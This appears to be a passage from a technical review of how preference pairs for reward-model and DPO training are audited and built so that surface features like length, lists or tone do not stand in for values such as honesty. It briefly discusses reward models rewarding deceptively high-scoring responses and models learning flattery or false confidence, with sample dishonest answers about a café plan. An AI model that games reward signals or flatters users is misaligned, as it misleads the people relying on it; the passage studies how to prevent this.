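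When a reward model disagrees with a human label, the label may be wrong. On pairs where a reward model disagreed with the label both before and after training on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label only 34% of the time.

### Finding features automatically

The checks above depend on a list of suspects. Movva and colleagues developed a method that writes its own list. It works in three steps:

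1. A program converts both responses in each pair to embeddings and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four of them for each pair.
2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, for example as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match.
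3. A regression estimates how each feature affects the label, given the difference in length.

For responses A and B, the regression in the last step is

P(A is chosen) = σ( α + β · z + γ · ℓ )

where z is how much more of the feature A has than B, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is easier to interpret.

They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with a single correct answer. Some of the results are:

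| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

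The second HH-RLHF result matters for honesty because a model trained on these pairs could learn to sound certain whether or not it knows the answer. Movva and colleagues note that earlier work had found more overconfidence after training on HH-RLHF. The datasets also contradict each other. Jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and lower it in HH-RLHF, and annotators reject refusals in LMArena but reject compliance with harmful requests in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixes these datasets may therefore weaken the contrast that one of them was meant to supply.

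The first two steps don't use the labels, so a developer can run them before paying annotators. Movva and colleagues used them to compare PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose participants received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses, sampled from 21 models at high temperature, differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model refused to answer. Community Alignment's responses, which a single model wrote to be diverse, differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. High-temperature sampling, the standard approach, seems to produce mainly surface contrasts. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of temperature, because the datasets also differed in the number of models and the instructions given to them.

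Some evidence suggests that the features are real. In Community Alignment, people explained some of their choices, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. In LMArena, the team reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data answered 46.2% of a benchmark's safety questions correctly, up from 8.9% (guessing would give 25%). The model's other scores hardly changed. The LMArena result shows that the refusal feature affected what the model learned and was not just correlated with the labels.

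For most features no such test exists, and a correlation can mislead. When the researchers read the pairs behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. The result probably doesn't reflect indifference to the environment, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model might still learn to penalize the subject even where it is relevant.

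Embeddings are also unlikely to show whether an answer is correct, which is partly why Movva and colleagues excluded mathematics and programming. Two versions of the answer about the US election, one with the right number of electors and one with the wrong number, would have almost the same embedding. The method could therefore discover that chosen responses sound confident, but probably not that they are false.

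Nor does it find everything. Its features captured about two thirds of what a fine-tuned reward model could predict beyond chance. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimate how much such a search has left out, with a technique that ecologists use to count animals they have not caught. They search in rounds. If the last round improved predictions by G, and a share μ of the features it proposed had not come up before, the value of the undiscovered features is at most about

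G · μ / (1 − μ)

plus an allowance for rare but important ones. For example, if the last round added 0.6 points of accuracy and a quarter of its proposals were new, the main term is 0.6 × 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.2 points. The estimate assumes that searches tend to find important features first.

Spangher and colleagues applied this to 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including fiction, journalism and mathematics. In every field, a model trained on the full texts predicted people's preferences better than all describable features together, even after allowing for features not yet found. The texts were not chatbot responses, but if the same holds for preference pairs, no list of features will fully capture what separates chosen from rejected responses.

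### Pairs in which value and surface conflict

The most direct check uses pairs in which the intended value favours one response and the surface feature favours the other. If honest answers in the training data are usually longer, each test pair would contain a short honest answer and a long false one. A model that has learned only to prefer longer answers will get all of these wrong.

Testing a reward model on pairs where the honest answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter shows how much honesty and length each contribute to its scores. Suppose the model scores a long honest answer 3.0 points higher than a short false one, and a short honest answer 0.4 points higher than a long false one. If the effects of honesty and length add, honesty contributes half the sum of the two margins, or 1.7 points, and length contributes half the difference, or 1.3. The model ranks both pairs correctly,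 so its accuracy would not reveal that length affects its scores almost as much as honesty does.

Standard benchmarks contain too few pairs in which only one response has a list to show whether a reward model is biased toward lists. Zhang and colleagues found that such pairs make up about 4% of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs and 12% of its safety pairs. They removed these pairs and scored two reward models on the rest. One model preferred the version of a response with a list 92.5% of the time, and it scored 98.3% on ordinary chat. The other, which they had trained to ignore lists, preferred that version 54.0% of the time and scored 98.4%.

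There is little published evidence from conflicting pairs, at least for chatbot responses. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which bold text led GPT-4 to prefer the worse of two answers, but they don't report how often this happens. The rewritten pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* vary surface features and are meant to hold quality fixed, so they test whether a model favors a feature but not whether it favors that feature over honesty. The hotel experiment by Moya and colleagues reversed the usual relationship between quality and irrelevant details, but it used invented hotels instead of chatbot responses.

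A conflict test also covers only the features that its makers chose. A reward model could pass a test of honesty against length and still score a confident falsehood higher than a hesitant truth. The pairs can also introduce new confounds. If a model lengthens the false answers by adding more false statements, it also makes them worse, and the test will underestimate the reward model's bias toward length.

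## How can pairs be built so that mainly the intended difference remains?

If an audit shows that chosen responses are longer or warmer than rejected ones, a developer can create one response by editing the other, so that little changes besides the intended difference. They can also search existing responses for close pairs, or keep the pairs they have and add ties that teach the model to disregard a surface feature.

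The question about the café plan that leaves out rent can illustrate all three methods. Suppose a model answers, "What a lovely plan! You're sure to make a profit." A second model that answers from scratch may be honest, but may also use headings, list six other costs and leave out the compliment. Training on that pair would reward all these differences.

### Editing one response into the other

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced CLAIR in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. The model being trained writes a response, which becomes the rejected response. A stronger model then improves it with as few changes as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen response. Here the stronger model could keep the compliment and replace the promise: "What a lovely plan! It leaves out rent, though, so it can't show a profit yet."

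The DPO formula shows why this helps. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each given the text before it. Up to the first difference between the two responses, these terms are equal and cancel in the margin, so the compliment has no direct effect on the loss. Identical words after that point don't cancel completely, because the text before them differs.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the reviser. They asked it to improve clarity, correctness and engagement rather than a particular value. They also built three comparison datasets from the same prompts. In two of these, a judge picked the better of two responses, which came from Llama in one dataset and from other models in the other. In the third, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch.

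The table shows how similar the chosen and rejected responses were. Overlap is the number of tokens the two share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last two columns give the largest gain, in points, on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers.

| Source of the pairs | Overlap | Character edits between responses | Gain with DPO (June / August) | Gain with APO-zero (June / August) |
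|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision (CLAIR) | 43.1% | 1,108 | +0.55 / +5.05 | +7.65 / +5.95 |
| Judge, Llama's own responses | 39.1% | 1,258 | +4.00 / +5.20 | +4.65 / +5.35 |
| Judge, other models' responses | 18.1% | 1,203 | +1.10 / +4.30 | +0.80 / +4.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo from scratch over Llama | 24.4% | 1,607 | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 |

The revised pairs are the closest on both measures, but the revisions are far from minimal. Fewer than half of the tokens overlap, and turning one response into the other takes more than 1,100 edits. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo corrects a miscount of Paris restaurants but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

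The first and last rows are the most useful comparison, because in both datasets GPT-4 Turbo produced every chosen response and Llama every rejected one. DPO did better with the revised pairs, by 5.6 points on the June test and 8.2 on the August test. So pairs from the same two models can help or harm, depending on how closely the responses match.

The comparison with judged pairs is less favourable. Under DPO, pairs that a judge picked from Llama's own responses did better than the revised pairs in June and about equally well in August. The revised pairs led only with APO-zero, an objective from the same paper:

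APO-zero loss = σ( r(y⁻) ) − σ( r(y⁺) )

Here r(y) is β times the response's log-ratio, as in DPO. This loss directly raises the chosen response's probability, while DPO can let the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fall. The difference may matter more for pairs that share much of their wording. On 100 held-out pairs from each dataset, DPO at first behaved like APO-zero and later like an objective designed to lower both probabilities.

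The 7.65-point gain also comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, which was chosen by its score on the test itself. The average gain across all 18 was 2.93 points.

### The reviser's style

Revision leaves authorship as a confound. GPT-4 Turbo edited every chosen response and none of the rejected ones, so any habit in its writing still predicts the label. Length appears to have been one such habit. DPO on the revised pairs lengthened Llama's AlpacaEval answers by an average of 966 characters, compared with 341 for pairs that a judge picked from Llama's own responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the reviser not to add length, but developers can only give such instructions about habits they have noticed.

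A more general solution is to have the same model write both sides, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did when they rewrote each answer twice and discarded the original. For the café pair, the reviser would write the honest version, then edit it back into a false one. Neither response would be Llama's own text, so training would do less to correct the mistakes Llama actually makes.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train reward models on pairs made by either improving or worsening an answer. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to change one of them. If the original was weak on that attribute, the model improves it and the rewrite is the chosen answer. If the original was strong, the model worsens it and the original is chosen. The model's prose therefore appears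 in both chosen and rejected answers, though not necessarily equally often. Srivastava and colleagues warn that changing one attribute can also change others. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer.

### Selecting close pairs from existing responses

CLAIR needs a stronger model to make the revisions. Huang and Goyal avoid this by choosing pairs from responses that already exist. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), is high when a reward model sees a large difference in quality between two responses that are otherwise close:

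DCRM = ( σ(reward margin) − 0.5 ) / ( edit distance + log-probability difference + 1 )

The edit distance counts the tokens that must change to turn one response into the other. The log-probability difference is the gap between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses.

Huang and Goyal compared datasets in which one model wrote both responses in a pair with datasets in which two models wrote one each. A reward model labelled the pairs, except in one dataset, where the researchers always marked the response from the generally stronger model as preferred. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder questions.

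| Pairs | Average DCRM (× 100,000) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 14.2 | 10.9 |
| Both from the model being trained | 7.53 | 22.8 | 18.9 |
| Both from Gemma-2-9B | 3.15 | 24.6 | 15.9 |
| Both from Mistral-7B | 1.68 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral, labelled by reward | 1.17 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| The same pairs, with Gemma always chosen | 0.44 | 10.3 | 14.9 |

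The last two rows contain the same responses. The reward model preferred Gemma's response in about 70% of the pairs, so always choosing Gemma changed the label on the other 30%. The label could then be predicted perfectly from which model wrote the response. The AlpacaEval score fell by almost half, to below its level before training, though the Arena-Hard score rose slightly. One difference between the two models was that Gemma's responses contained more emojis than Mistral's, and the trained model's writing also showed this difference. The experiment can't separate the effect of the less accurate labels from that of the perfect confound.

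Geng and colleagues also used fixed labels and got good results, but they paired two sizes of Qwen. Models from one family probably share much of their style, so size would account for more of the difference between their responses than it does between Gemma's and Mistral's. Neither team tested this explanation.

Across the trained models, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was nearly as strong for the log-probability difference alone (−0.55) and weaker for the reward margin alone (0.43). Because the datasets also differed in which models wrote them, the correlation doesn't show that a higher DCRM causes better training.

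A more direct test kept the same pool of responses and changed only how pairs were selected. Huang and Goyal's best-of-N² pairing compares every possible pair and keeps the one with the highest DCRM, instead of pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. With responses from the model being trained, this raised the AlpacaEval score from 22.8 to 24.8 for Llama 3.2 but only from 22.36 to 22.41 for Llama 2. With Mistral's responses, it added about 2 points for both models. The largest gain, from 20.0 to 24.5, came from pairing Gemma's responses with Mistral's, but in that comparison the pool also grew, from one response per model to several.

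The selected pairs still differed in many other ways. GPT-4o-mini listed the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs. In pairs written by Llama 3.2, 43.3% of the differences were relevant and favoured the chosen response under the usual method, compared with 44.8% under the new one.

For the café question, suppose that a reward model scores honesty and that the flattering lie is the rejected response. Three invented candidates for the chosen one would score:

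| Candidate | Reward margin | Sum of the two distances | DCRM (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, formal report on the missing rent | 2.0 | 199 | 1.9 |
| The same warm reply, corrected to mention rent | 1.0 | 29 | 7.7 |
| The same lie with "lovely" changed to "nice" | 0.1 | 2 | 8.3 |

DCRM correctly ranks the warm correction above the formal report. But it ranks the reworded lie highest, because dividing a tiny reward margin by an even tinier distance gives a large number. This should be rare when models write their responses independently, since Huang and Goyal's pairs differed by hundreds of tokens. It could be common among small revisions, so a developer using them would need to set a minimum reward margin. When Huang and Goyal selected pairs only for closeness, Llama 2 scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 22.4 when they used DCRM and 12.6 before training.

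The measure also depends on which traits the reward model scores highly. If the model gives longer answers higher scores, extra length would count as part of the desired difference.

### Adding ties

The third method adds new pairs without changing the existing ones. For the café question, the developer adds two equally honest answers that differ in tone, such as "The plan leaves out rent" and "What a lovely plan! It leaves out rent, though." The developer labels each answer as chosen half the time, either by including the pair in both orders or by tossing a coin.

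Let m be the margin of the plain answer over the warm one. The loss, averaged over both labels, is

tie loss = −½ · [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

If the model prefers the plain answer by a margin of 2, the loss is 0.127 when the label matches that preference and 2.127 when it doesn't, for an average of 1.127. The average loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the margin is 0 and the model has no preference.

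Training reaches that point because the two labels push with unequal strength. At a margin of 2, the label that agrees pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.119, while the one that disagrees pushes it down with a strength of 0.881. The average is a downward push of 0.381. In general, the slope of the tie loss is

½ · tanh( m / 2 )

where tanh is a curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0. The push therefore disappears when the model is indifferent and never exceeds one half. In the log-linear model, it affects only the weight on tone, because the two answers don't differ in honesty.

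In the example with value and length, the chosen response was always better by 1 unit and longer by 3, so at a training margin of 3, length contributed 2.7 and value only 0.3. If the developer adds one tie per pair, with a length difference of 3, the pushes on the length weight balance at the same margin when length contributes about 0.19 and value 2.81. The model would then prefer a response that is better by 1 unit even if it were 3 units shorter.

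Training on a tie has little effect if the model is already nearly indifferent between the two responses. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues first train a model on the ordinary pairs, measure its margin on every tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins, whichever response the model prefers. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and these ties. They prove that this selection rule is the best one that uses only the margins, in the log-linear model and under an assumption about how the ties are distributed.

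The researchers tested the method on two tasks with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In a new version of the hotel task, better hotels usually also looked better on seven irrelevant details. To make a tie, they copied the chosen hotel's profile and replaced those seven details with another hotel's. The second task used pairs of safe and unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. The safe response was always chosen, and they inserted blue diamond emojis so that it nearly always had more of them than the unsafe one. Each tie paired the safe response with the same text without emojis.

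The table compares ties selected by margin with the same number picked at random. The test reversed the correlation between quality and the irrelevant features in the two Llama tasks and removed it in the two simulations.

| Task | Ties added | Accuracy with random ties | Accuracy with selected ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels (Llama) | 500 | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis (Llama) | 500 | 59.3% | 68.4% |
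| Log-linear simulation | 100 | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| Small neural network | 500 | 71.1% | 73.8% |

Without ties, the log-linear model scored 71.0%. A model can also do well on a reversed test by learning to penalize emojis, so Moya and colleagues use tests without the correlation to check that ties remove a preference instead of reversing it. Ties slightly reduce accuracy when the surface feature still predicts quality. Adding all 500 ties lowered the log-linear model's accuracy on data like its training set from 86.0% to 84.2%.

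The emoji task most resembles values training, since safety is the intended difference and emojis are a surface feature. But the researchers could make perfect ties because they had inserted the emojis themselves. Nobody can be sure that removing a compliment or a confident tone leaves the rest of the meaning intact.

Imperfect ties are a particular problem for selection by margin. For example, an editor removing the compliment might also remove the warning about rent by mistake. A model that has learned some honesty would strongly prefer the version with the warning, so this faulty tie would get a large margin and be among the first selected. Training on it would reduce the model's preference for honesty. Moya and colleagues leave the construction of reliable ties to future work. Until then, a developer could have people check the ties with the largest margins before using them.

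### Ties made from answers to other questions

Building a tied pair that differs in tone requires knowing that tone is a problem. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoid this by pairing two responses taken from other prompts and labeling them a tie. For example, they might pair a cheerful recipe with a terse explanation of tax law under the café question, which neither answers. A reward model that still prefers the recipe must be responding to something other than how well the recipe answers the question.

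The researchers call such ties neutral pairs. They also add pairs in which the chosen response was written for the prompt and the rejected one was borrowed from another prompt. Because the borrowed response may be long, cheerful or full of lists, these pairs make surface features less useful for predicting the label. The researchers started with 700,000 ordinary pairs and had 2.4 million after discarding most of the additions that were already easy for a reward model.

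A reward model based on Gemma-2-9B and trained on this data scored 84.15% on RewardBench, up from 80.61%. Its safety score rose from 78.5% to 83.9%, but its reasoning score fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A model trained with DPO on pairs labeled by this reward model scored 52.5 on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.5 when the ordinary reward model labeled the pairs, and its answers were 29% shorter. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that adding data this way was effective.

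The neutral pairs contributed little to this result. Without them, the AlpacaEval score was still 51.7, and on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, the model scored slightly higher (8.44 instead of 8.31). Most of the benefit must have come from the pairs that contrast relevant responses with irrelevant ones.

Those pairs are a poor fit for teaching values. Liu, Xiong and colleagues assume that even a rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt, so the flattering lie about the café would be chosen over an honest answer to another user's question. The pair teaches relevance and, if anything, works against honesty. The neutral pairs have a similar problem. They treat anything that doesn't depend on the prompt as a surface feature, but an insult or instructions for making a weapon can be objectionable whatever the question was. Ties like those in *Selective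 Tie Learning* avoid this by keeping both responses on topic and equal in value, but someone has to choose the surface feature that differs.

Srivastava and colleagues combined their rewrites with ties, which they made by attaching both responses of a pair to an unrelated question. They trained reward models this way on UltraFeedback, and trained others with the method from *RRM*, so the two can be compared. The figures below are for Gemma-2-9B models that either compare two responses directly or score each one separately.

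| Training data | RewardBench, direct comparison | Safety part | RewardBench, separate scores | Safety part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 81.2% | 77.5% | 79.1% | 69.3% |
| *RRM* | 82.5% | 74.7% | 83.5% | 73.1% |
| Rewrites and ties | 87.8% | 87.1% | 85.5% | 84.1% |

The improvement was largest on safety, the part most relevant to values. Every kind of tie tested did better than the rewrites alone. In one kind, similar to the ties in *Selective Tie Learning*, a model rewrote the rejected response so that it matched the content of the chosen one but kept its own style. These ties worked best on reWordBench, which rewords prompts and responses without changing their meaning. Ties with an unrelated question worked best on RewardBench. Ties may have mattered less in *RRM* because the pairs with irrelevant responses had already balanced the surface features.

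### Can close pairs still contain varied failures?

Close pairs seem to conflict with diverse rejected responses. If every rejected response is a lightly edited copy of the chosen one, the rejected responses to a prompt also resemble each other. But they can still fail in different ways, as these edits of one honest answer to the café question show:

| Failure type | Response |
|---|---|
| None (chosen) | The plan leaves out rent, so I can't say whether the café will make money. |
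| Flattery | The plan leaves out rent, but with talent like yours the café will make money. |
| Invented source | The plan leaves out rent, but a Harvard study shows the café will make money. |
| Blunt lie | The plan includes every cost, and its figures show that the café will make money. |
| Evasion | The plan raises many questions. Only you can know whether the café will make money. |

All five responses have 15 words and end the same way. A developer could use one as the chosen response and pair it with each of the other four, giving each pair a weight of one quarter. Length would then explain none of the labels, and no single failure would explain all of them.

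Selecting the closest pairs could undo this variety. Flattery and the invented source each require changing five words of the honest answer, while evasion requires seven and the blunt lie eight. If a reward model scored the difference in honesty the same in all four pairs, a method that kept only the closest pair would always drop the blunt lie and the evasive answer. If this happened across thousands of prompts, the dataset would have only one or two kinds of failure. Selecting the best pair within each failure type would prevent this.

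None of the four edits includes "I can't say", so a model could learn to express uncertainty whether or not it has reason to. The dataset would also need prompts with a complete plan, where "Yes, the figures show a profit" is the honest answer and a needless "I can't say" is one of the rejected answers. Rating a plain and a warm version of each honest answer as equally good would reduce any preference about tone.

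Editing can also become a confound if the chosen response is always an original and the rejected ones are always edited, as in the POVID dataset. The model that edits the rejected responses should therefore also rewrite the honest answer, and in some pairs it should start from a false answer and correct it.

This design is a proposal. Searches found no experiment that trained a language model on several rejected responses per prompt, each minimally different from the chosen response and failing in a different way. The closest work, by Srivastava and colleagues, changes one attribute at a time and adds pairs labeled as ties. But they trained only reward models and did not vary the number of attributes while holding the number of pairs fixed, so their results don't show whether the variety of attributes helped.

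*HARVE* (2026) provides indirect support. It introduces a test of 1,203 matched pairs of good and deceptively high-scoring responses, sorted into 13 patterns of failure. All eight reward models tested had severe weaknesses on particular patterns. The researchers corrected them without further training by finding the directions in a model's internal representation that correspond to selected patterns and removing their influence on the score. They conclude that several directions describe these failures better than isolated surface cues do. If the same is true of dishonesty, training on pairs with only one kind of lie would not address other kinds. However, the study edits reward models and doesn't test what a language model learns from such pairs.

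Some failures can't be made with a small edit. A response can mislead through its choice of facts over several paragraphs, and flattery can build gradually over a long conversation. One-sentence changes would leave these out, so a dataset would also need some failures that models write in full, even though those pairs would differ in more ways.

With four rejected responses per prompt, a dataset of 4,000 pairs also covers only 1,000 prompts. Reusing each honest answer four times makes sense if the answers take a lot of work to produce, as they did for Sencar and colleagues, whose scholars wrote most of them. Otherwise, the developer could use 4,000 prompts with one rejected response each and assign the failure types at random. The dataset would contain the same mix of failures over a wider range of subjects, and random assignment would keep any one failure from being associated with a particular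 subject.
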